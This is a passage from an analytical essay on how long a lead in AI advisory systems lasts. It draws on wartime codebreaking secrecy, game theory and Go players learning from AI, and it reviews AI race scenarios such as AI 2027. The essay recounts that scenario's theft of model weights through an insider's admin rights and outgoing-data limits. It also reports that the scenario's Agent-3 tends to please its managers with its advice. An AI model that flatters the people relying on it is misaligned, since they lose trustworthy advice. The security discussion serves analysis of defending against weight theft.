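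Hiding the source of the intelligence made it less persuasive. Arthur Harris, the head of RAF Bomber Command, received some information from Enigma without learning its source. The historian Frederick Taylor argues that Harris saw orders to bomb oil plants as a distraction because he didn't know how good the evidence for them was. Similarly, if a government hid its AI adviser from most of its officials, an ambassador who got a surprising instruction with no explanation might carry it out half-heartedly.

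### Yamamoto, Midway and Coventry

On 14 April 1943 the Americans intercepted the travel schedule of Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who commanded Japan's main fleet and had planned the attack on Pearl Harbor. Admiral Chester Nimitz, the commander of the US Pacific Fleet, knew that an ambush might lead Japan to change its code. He went ahead because Japan had nobody of comparable stature to replace Yamamoto. According to HistoryNet, he asked for every effort to make the attack "appear fortuitous". On 18 April, American fighters took a roundabout 600-mile route from Guadalcanal and shot down Yamamoto's plane.

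The cover story was that Australian coastwatchers, who reported Japanese movements from hiding places near Rabaul, had supplied the information. The pilots heard this story too but soon guessed the truth. As Cox (2018) writes in *Operation Vengeance*, their loose talk afterwards so angered the navy that it gave the mission's commander a lesser medal than it had first proposed.

A single event like this can be as strong a piece of evidence as dozens of ordinary decisions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Japanese officer saw a 10% chance that the Americans had broken the code. If he thought the ambush was 90% likely with a broken code and 1% likely otherwise, the ambush would raise his estimate to 91%. But if he thought coastwatchers made it 30% likely even with a secure code, his estimate would rise only to 25%. A cover story can therefore help even if nobody fully believes it, as long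 as it makes the event less surprising.

The role of codebreaking in Yamamoto's death stayed secret until the end of the war. N.Z. Press Association's *Yamamoto's End* reported it in September 1945.

A newspaper put the same code at risk the year before Yamamoto's death. On 7 June 1942, just after the Battle of Midway, the *Chicago Tribune* named the Japanese ships and described Japan's strategy in an article headed "Navy Had Word of Jap Plan to Strike at Sea", as the National Security Archive (2017) recounts. The government sought criminal charges, but the grand jury returned no indictment, according to the Associated Press's *Testimony from WWII probe of Tribune could go public* (2016). A trial would itself have drawn attention to the secret.

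Japan changed its codebook that August, but the historian Elliot Carlson, whose book the National Security Archive quotes, found no connection to the article. The Japanese navy kept using versions of the same code until the end of the war, and Carlson argues that it would have adopted a completely different system if it had known the code was broken. In 1927, by contrast, British ministers made a more explicit disclosure by quoting decrypted Soviet telegrams in public, and Moscow changed its ciphers.

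The best-known story about protecting Ultra is probably false. In a 1974 book, Frederick Winterbotham, who had organised the distribution of decrypts, wrote that Churchill knew in advance about the German air raid on Coventry of 14 November 1940 and left the city unwarned to protect the source. Winterbotham wrote from memory, without access to the archives. According to the records, decrypts had warned of a large raid but hadn't clearly identified the target. Churchill expected it to be London and returned there that afternoon. The RAF probably learned the real target from German radio navigation beams a few hours before the attack. It tried to jam the beams and sent up fighters. Commanders did sometimes delay using Ultra until they had a cover story.

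### Why German investigators kept trusting Enigma

German investigators had much better evidence than a newspaper article. Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER*, a declassified NSA study, reports that in late 1939 they found decrypts of German messages among captured Polish papers. They also noticed that Poland had paid two mathematics students unusually large salaries. As a precaution, they changed the procedure for sending Enigma's message settings and increased the plugboard's cable pairs from six to ten. But they thought breaking the machine would have taken more equipment than Poland was likely to have.

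In early August 1943, Allied forces turned up at every U-boat meeting point. That month a German agent in the US Navy Department reported that the Americans were reading the U-boats' orders. The German navy preferred to blame radar and treason. Blaming radar was reasonable, because the Allies had introduced a type that the U-boats' warning receivers couldn't detect. The Naval History and Heritage Command describes a long search for other causes, including infra-red detectors and radiation from the U-boats' own equipment.

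The Germans also kept the evidence in separate places. The navy apparently didn't know about the Polish decrypts, and the armed forces' high command didn't know about the agent in Washington, because Hitler had ordered in 1940 that secrets go only to people who needed them. Anyone who knew both facts would have had a strong reason to doubt that Enigma was secure.

*Delusions of Intelligence*, a history of Ultra's secrecy, describes numerous German inquiries that all certified the ciphers as secure. Thimbleby attributes such judgements to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence for what one already believes and dismiss the rest as coincidence. Meyer, however, describes German doubts about Enigma. The German navy conceded that the Allies had almost certainly read U-boat messages for a short time in 1943, but believed they could have done so only with captured or betrayed settings.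 Late in 1942 the German air force's chief signals officer called Enigma only 50% secure and stopped sending operational orders by radio. Some units moved their most secret messages to a cipher teleprinter, which the Allies could also read.

In March 1944 the Allies carelessly sank a tanker at a meeting point in the Indian Ocean without arranging another explanation for how they had found it. The German navy responded by giving each U-boat its own cipher settings. That year a lieutenant named Frowein showed that correctly guessing 50 letters of a message was enough to find an Enigma key. The navy decorated him and ordered new rotors, but it ordered them too late.

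The Allies also waited for proof before replacing their convoy cipher, even though they were reading German messages at the time, so the Germans weren't unusually foolish. Meyer doubts the wartime doctrine that a codebreaking success will be lost if the enemy learns anything about it, because the Germans learned so much and still kept Enigma.

This history may be too reassuring about AI. German officers wanted to believe Enigma was secure, whereas a government that fears it is behind in AI will look for signs that it is. It also doesn't need proof before acting, since a better AI adviser would be useful whatever its opponent has.

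### Saving the advantage for the right moment

Game theorists have studied when a player should avoid using secret knowledge. In the 1960s Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler analysed repeated games in which one player knows something important and the other can learn it by watching the first player's moves.

A fishing dispute gives a simple example. For a ten-day season, all the fish are in either the northern or the southern waters, and only one country's fleet knows which. Each day the fleet goes to one area and a rival's patrol blocks one. The fleet catches fish only if it goes where they are and the patrol is blocking the other area. The patrol sees where the fleet goes but not what it catches, and chooses at random until it learns where the fish are.

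| The fleet's plan | Average number of catches |
| --- | --- |
| Go to the fish every day | 0.5 |
| Choose at random every day | 2.5 |
| Choose at random for nine days, then go to the fish | 2.75 |

If the informed player goes to the fish every day, it succeeds half the time on the first day and never again, because the patrol learns where to go. Keeping the knowledge completely secret works much better, and saving it for the last day works better still. In other games of this kind, the informed player does best by using what it knows only some of the time.

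The fleet has to hold back because the patrol can block it. A rival can't usually block good advice this way, so a government with a better AI adviser has less reason to hold back. The exception is advice that exploits a weakness the rival could fix. For example, if the adviser notices that the rival's negotiators always give way in the last hour before a deadline, the government should save this for an important negotiation, because the rival may correct the habit once it notices.

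### What a rival can learn by watching

A rival that learns of a superior adviser still has to get one of its own, but it can copy a strategy without one. If an AI invents a better way to structure a ceasefire, every foreign ministry can read the published agreement and use the idea in its own negotiations.

Go players have been learning from a stronger AI since March 2016, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, scored 5.8 million moves that professionals had made between 1950 and 2021. They used another superhuman program, KataGo, as the judge:

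decision quality = 100% − (chance of winning after KataGo's choice − chance after the human's choice)

The quality of human Go moves changed little in the 66 years before AlphaGo, then rose sharply. Memorising the program's moves can't fully explain the rise, because the roughly 60% of human moves that differed from KataGo's choice also improved. Players' replies also improved when an opponent departed from the program's preferred line. Players left known sequences earlier in the game, and the quality of their new moves rose by about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for other moves. They had evidently learned something from the programs that they could apply on their own.

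Professional Go players learned little from AlphaGo just by watching it play. In their study of 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals, Shin, Kim and Kim found almost no improvement between March 2016 and October 2017, when players could see AlphaGo's moves but not the reasoning behind them. The quality of players' first 50 moves improved markedly after the release of Leela Zero and similar free programs, which let them see the program's evaluation of any position and its reply to each possible move. Professionals who were doing military service and had no access to the programs didn't improve.

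Some of the later improvement may have been a delayed effect of AlphaGo, and players in the army presumably practised less. Still, experts learned surprisingly little from watching a far better player for 19 months. A rival that only observes the leader's decisions will probably learn slowly too, and it sees far fewer decisions than the Go players did and is much less certain what each was meant to achieve.

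But Go players in 2016 had no public program strong enough to explain AlphaGo's moves, whereas a rival government whose AI is seven months behind can ask it why the leader's last move worked. Recognising a good idea is usually easier than inventing it, so a slightly weaker model may be able to explain many strategies it wouldn't have proposed. Public moves such as treaties and sanctions would be the easiest to copy, perhaps within weeks. Strategies that depend on secret information would be harder to copy, because the rival's model would lack what it needed to explain them.

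### Reasons to advertise a better adviser

Some advantages are worth more when the rival knows about them. The political scientists Green and Long (2017) open *Invisible Doomsday Machines* with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine that deters nobody because it hasn't yet told the world. Their later article, *Conceal or Reveal?*, argues that states in a long peacetime competition often have good reasons to reveal secret capabilities. States are more likely to reveal a capability if they can duplicate it, so that losing it matters less, and if the rival may be unable to counter it.

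Both conditions seem to favour advertising an AI adviser. The leader's companies keep producing better models, and good advice is hard to counter. The main danger is that the rival will copy the adviser. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) debate this problem in *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks*, in response to Green and Long's article.

In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, Jensen identifies three situations in which a state might reveal a secret capability during a crisis. It can do so instead of taking military action, to make brinkmanship less risky, or to compensate for weakness on the battlefield. A weaker state might reveal that an excellent AI is planning its defence, hoping that its opponent would then hesitate to test that defence.

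Revealing a capability can also lead a rival to waste money. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* describes how states can provoke competitors into spending on countermeasures to a capability they only partly understand. War on the Rocks cites the unveiling of America's B-2 and F-117 stealth aircraft as a successful use of this approach against the Soviet Union. The argument is weaker for AI, because a rival that responds to a better adviser by spending more on its own AI is buying something useful and may catch up sooner.

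Being known to have a superior adviser could help or hurt the leader in bargaining. If the rival believes that the leader foresees its moves, it may give up a bluff early, but it will also become suspicious of the leader's offers. Suppose two states are dividing an area of seabed, and neither knows for certain where the oil is. If the leader has a famously good adviser and asks for the eastern half, the rival will suspect that the oil is there and refuse. The adviser would be more useful in that negotiation if the rival didn't know about it.

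A government that wants to advertise its AI has to prove its claim, because any state can say that its AI is the best. It could give a neutral organisation several hundred sealed forecasts and open them after the events. If its adviser got 70% right on questions where ordinary forecasters get 55%, the rival would learn as much from 93 forecasts as from almost eight years of monthly decisions. The forecasts wouldn't reveal the model or the government's plans if the government chose the subjects carefully. It would lose little by publishing them if its adviser runs on a model that is already on sale, but if the model is secret, the rival would learn that there is something worth stealing.

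## Lead times and weight theft in published AI race scenarios

Several researchers and companies have written scenarios of an AI race between the United States and China. Their lead times are assumptions, so they can't show how long a real lead would last. But the scenarios describe what could happen to a lead once AI systems do much of the research behind their own successors, which measurements of today's gaps don't cover.

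### The stolen model in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (2025) is a scenario about two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people to write it.

In mid-2026, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain, which has reached SL3, the security level meant to stop criminals and insiders. Chinese spies think they can steal a model's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain will tighten its security afterwards. They must choose between taking the current model, Agent-1, and waiting for a better one they may no longer be able to steal.

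In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain has Agent-2 by January 2027. The model makes the company's research on algorithms three times as fast, and the company keeps it internal. Chinese agents wait until February, then steal its weights. They use an insider's administrator rights to get into about 25 servers, extract the encryption keys and send roughly 100 gigabytes out of each server. The operation takes less than two hours.

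A theft that fast requires a network with few limits on outgoing data. At one gigabyte a second from each server, the thieves use a quarter of the data centre's outgoing capacity. If OpenBrain had capped all outgoing data at one megabyte a second, three terabytes of weights would have taken 35 days. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025) calls restricting outgoing connections the main challenge in reaching SL3, so it is odd that a company at SL3 loses its weights this way. An insider with enough authority might have been able to lift such a limit.

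Dean expects know-how to leak much more easily than weights. A thief would need only about a kilobyte of the most valuable ideas each month. Dean assumes that 0.5% of the staff with access to these ideas pass them to the other side, which is roughly the share of spies among the most important workers on the American atomic bomb project. He assumes the share rises to 1% in 2026, which would be 20 people out of 2,000 such employees. Security professionals whom Dean polled at workshops strongly agreed that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030, though people who attend AI security workshops are probably more worried than most.

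In AI 2027, DeepCent is running the stolen model by August 2027 and has trained it further. It is two months behind OpenBrain but progresses at only half the pace, mainly because it has half as much computing power. The American government has also caught the last Chinese spy by wiretapping OpenBrain's employees, so DeepCent has to train its own models from then on, and the gap is more likely to grow than shrink.

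### What other scenarios assume

*Situational Awareness*, a long essay published in June 2024 by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, had already argued that theft could decide the race. Aschenbrenner thought AI could compress ten years of algorithmic progress into one year or less, and that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence might be as decisive as American military superiority in the 1991 Gulf War. His greatest fear was that China would steal a model able to do AI research just as this acceleration began. He also predicted that American companies would leak crucial breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. Nobody outside the intelligence services can check this prediction, because Chinese companies could have matched American methods by rediscovering them or by distilling American models.

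In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivals would stop any state from gaining a dangerous lead in AI. They would sabotage its projects, first by hacking the training computers and, if necessary, by attacking data centres. The paper compares the resulting stalemate to nuclear deterrence. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the United States tries to sabotage DeepCent after the theft but does little damage, because China has already moved 40% of its AI computing to an isolated site.

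The disagreement is largely about whether states can protect huge data centres in time. Sabotage would also be more effective at delaying the next model than at removing the present one. The advisory system for 500 officials described earlier needed only a few hundred chips, which a government could hide in an ordinary building.

The AI Futures Project has since published two more scenarios. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, from January 2026, DeepCent is more than six months behind, steals Agent-2 and prepares to release it as its own model, Deep-1. *AI 2040*, from July, is a recommendation in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to both *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, calls a joint regulatory regime the plan's "linchpin". A lead matters less under such an agreement,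 although each side would still worry that the other was cheating.

In Anthropic's *2028* (2026), US models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's by 2028 if the United States tightens chip controls and stops distillation. If it doesn't, China is only a few months behind and may gain more from AI by putting it to use faster. Anthropic wants the tighter controls, so it has an interest in making the difference between the two outcomes look large.

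| Scenario | Assumed lead | Theft and security | How the gap then moves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Situational Awareness* | Large only if companies keep their secrets | Weak security, with theft most dangerous as AI takes over research | Theft could wipe it out |
| *AI 2027* | 6 months in mid-2026 | China steals Agent-2 in February 2027, with OpenBrain at SL3 | 2 months by August 2027, probably growing |
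| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Too small to be decisive | Sabotage matters more than theft | Rivals attack before it gets large |
| *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* | Over 6 months | China steals Agent-2, with spies in every leading American company | DeepCent adopts the stolen model as its own |
| Anthropic, with tighter controls | 12 to 24 months in 2028 | Less distillation and smuggling | Keeps growing |
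| Anthropic, without them | A few months in 2028 | Distillation and smuggled or rented chips | Stays small |

The six-month figure appears twice, but both scenarios come from the same group, so this is one opinion rather than two.

That opinion has held up well so far. Most tests in 2026 put Chinese models four to eight months behind, and security reviews in December placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. No theft of frontier weights has become public, but the scenario's theft does not happen until February 2027.

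The assumption about Chinese computing looks less accurate. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent can work at half OpenBrain's pace because Beijing merges the country's AI effort around it. At the end of 2026, Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu were still separate companies, each with far less computing power than the American leaders. If one of them stole a model like Agent-2, it would probably progress more slowly than DeepCent does. In the scenario, China also makes its big gain through a single theft, whereas real Chinese developers have stayed close partly through continual distillation.

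### How much progress fits into seven months

These writers think a few months could be decisive because AI may speed up AI research. If a rival stays a fixed number of months behind, the amount of progress separating the two sides is

progress covered by the lead = length of the lead × pace of progress

The table applies this to Chinese models' average lag so far of seven months, and uses Epoch AI's 14 points a year as today's pace.

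| Pace of progress | Progress in seven months, at today's pace | Points on Epoch AI's index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Today's | 7 months | 8 |
| 3 times today's | 1 year 9 months | 25 |
| 10 times today's | 5 years 10 months | 82 |

GPT-5 scores 20 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the index. At three times today's pace, a state seven months behind would face a larger gap than that. The last figure is far beyond anything the index has measured, so it shows only how quickly the gap could become enormous.

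If the rival speeds up in the same way seven months later, the lead is still seven months, but the rival's advice is much worse in the meantime. If the rival can't speed up, the lead also gets longer. A rival at today's pace would need almost six years to match what the leader achieves in seven months at ten times that pace.

This changes the meaning of the two-month gap in *AI 2027*. The scenario describes research speed with a multiplier for progress in algorithms. A multiplier of 10 means that the company makes ten weeks of ordinary progress in one week. Better algorithms account for about half of all AI progress, and the growth of computing power accounts for the other half and doesn't speed up, so

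overall pace = ½ × multiplier + ½

and a multiplier of 10 gives an overall pace of about five and a half. In 2026 OpenBrain's multiplier is about 1.5, so DeepCent's six-month lag amounts to seven or eight months of ordinary progress. During the summer of 2027 the multiplier rises from 10 to 25. Two months at those speeds are worth between 11 and 26 months of ordinary progress. By the calendar, the theft has helped DeepCent close two-thirds of the gap, but its models are further behind OpenBrain's than they were before.

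### Stealing a model before or after the speed-up

A thief who wants only advice gets less from a model stolen after AI progress speeds up, because the copy goes out of date faster. Progress that takes seven months at today's pace would take ten weeks at three times that pace and three weeks at ten times. If installation took two months at the tenfold pace, the model would be 20 months of ordinary progress out of date when the thief's officials started using it.

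A thief who also wants to do AI research gains something more lasting, since the copy can help build its own successor. Suppose the leader finishes a model that triples the overall pace of research, and the rival is seven months behind. A stolen model takes two months to install, and the rival then speeds up too. If the rival has as many computers as the leader, it also works at three times today's pace. If it has fewer, it works at one and a half times. Measured in months of progress at today's pace, the rival's shortfall is:

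| When the rival steals a model | After 6 months, equal computing | After 12 months, equal computing | After 6 months, less computing | After 12 months, less computing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 19 | 21 | 19 | 28.5 |
| At the start of the speed-up | 6 | 6 | 12 | 21 |
| Six months later | 19 | 6 | 19 | 12 |

Aschenbrenner's fear applies when both sides have equal computing power. An early theft lets the rival join the acceleration almost at once, so the leader never gets far ahead. A theft six months later leads to the same outcome, but only after the leader has had much better advice than the rival for eight months.

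When the rival has less computing power, the later theft leaves it closer to the leader after a year. A stolen model contains all the progress that went into it, and a state with few chips gains more by copying that progress than by trying to reproduce it. This gives the spies in *AI 2027* a good reason to wait, although waiting is risky because the leader may improve its security or win the contest in the meantime. The value of a later theft also makes strong security worthwhile for the leader, even if it comes too late to prevent an early one.

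### Evidence of a speed-up

The best evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a group that evaluates AI models, had staff at Anthropic for 11 weeks, interviewed researchers and examined internal data. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast wouldn't be surprising.

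METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models relies mainly on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

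METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert this into an AI-driven pace of 1.7 times the historical rate, which they estimate is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. At that pace, a seven-month lead equals about a year of progress at the historical rate.

They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. A company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose such an AI. They also think China could probably steal the training recipe for such a system, and maybe the weights. If they are right, a theft during 2027 could happen close to the moment Aschenbrenner feared.

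Their dates warrant caution because their forecasts have moved a lot. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's estimate for full automation of coding from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. As late as August 2026, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of the acceleration they now infer for November. Either the model or the estimate that contradicts it could be wrong, and METR itself was quite uncertain.

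*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), published in November, estimates that agents completed 46% of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, cites OpenAI figures showing that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing code for running models.

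Those are success rates on tasks, and they don't translate directly into faster progress. If AI did a share *s* of all research work instantly and the rest took as long as before,

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *s*)

If AI agents did 46% of the work, research would be 1.85 times as fast. They would have to do 67% for a threefold speed-up and 90% for a tenfold one. Some of the remaining work is waiting for experiments to run, and smarter agents can't always shorten that wait. OpenAI wrote in September that overall progress would probably be slower than its measures of coding and experiments suggested.

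The lead depends on whether the rival speeds up as well. If Anthropic and OpenAI sell the agents that their own researchers use, Chinese laboratories can use them too, as Alibaba has done with Claude. The leader then shares part of its acceleration with the rival. It can keep more of that acceleration by holding back its best models, but it loses the income from selling them.

### Whether a few months would be decisive

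Some critics accept that AI may improve quickly but doubt that governments could use it at the same speed. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that human and organisational change will limit the pace of society's transformation more than AI's capabilities will. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that also counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

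For an advisory system, their argument matters most after the model is finished. Suppose the leader's models are seven months ahead, but its government takes six months to put a new one to use while the rival's takes two. The leader's government then gets advice from a model only three months ahead of its rival's. Such delays matter more when progress is faster. If progress were ten times as fast as today, a government that took six months to install a model would be behind its own laboratories by the equivalent of five years of progress at today's pace.

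Anthropic, by contrast, expects a regime that controls a model with new military abilities to deploy them "in weeks, not years". That seems too fast for a large military or civil service, but a small office advising one leader could manage it. Slow institutions also do little to stop a company from using AI in its own research. Kapoor and colleagues' view is therefore a strong reason to doubt that a technical lead quickly becomes power over a rival, but a weaker reason to doubt that the lead will grow.

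Others doubt that the acceleration will continue, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's findings as showing no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns so far. Even *AI 2027* includes large bottlenecks. Its 200,000 copies of Agent-3 do the work of 50,000 of the best programmers, each sped up 30 times, yet OpenBrain's algorithms improve only four times as fast. *AI 2027* also predicts that progress will eventually run into hard limits. The five European scenarios in CFG's *The future of AI* range from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion.

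If there is a limit to how far AI can improve, a lead could grow very large and then disappear. If ten years of ordinary progress remain before that limit, a leader moving at ten times today's pace reaches it in a year. A rival following the same path seven months behind reaches it seven months later, and from then on both have equally good advice. The lead is decisive only if the leader uses those months to gain something the rival can't undo by catching up, such as a treaty, a conquest or control of the rival's computers.

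*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues that a narrow lead could be decisive if progress leads to superintelligence, but that using AI widely matters more than being first if AI remains uneven and eventually reaches limits. The essay treats the ease of catching up as a separate question, so rivals might easily copy a superintelligence or be unable to match a modest advantage.

All the dates and multipliers in these scenarios, including the two-month gap in *AI 2027*, are their writers' choices rather than measurements. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought that events in 2027 could plausibly go up to five times faster or slower than they described. A detailed scenario also comes true only if many guesses are all right. If it depended on five independent assumptions, each 70% likely, the chance of all five holding would be 17%. The scenarios are still useful because readers can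 change an assumption and see what follows.

Faster AI research might also improve strategic advice less than it improves programming. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's managers ask Agent-3 how to divide resources and deal with the government, and they trust it more as its short-term advice proves good. It is less helpful with decisions whose effects are hard to judge, because its training made it tend to please people. Real developers face the same problem because strategic advice is hard to score. A laboratory could therefore speed up research tenfold while its model's diplomatic judgement improved much more slowly, and a seven-month lead would give an advantage in advice closer to what it gives today.
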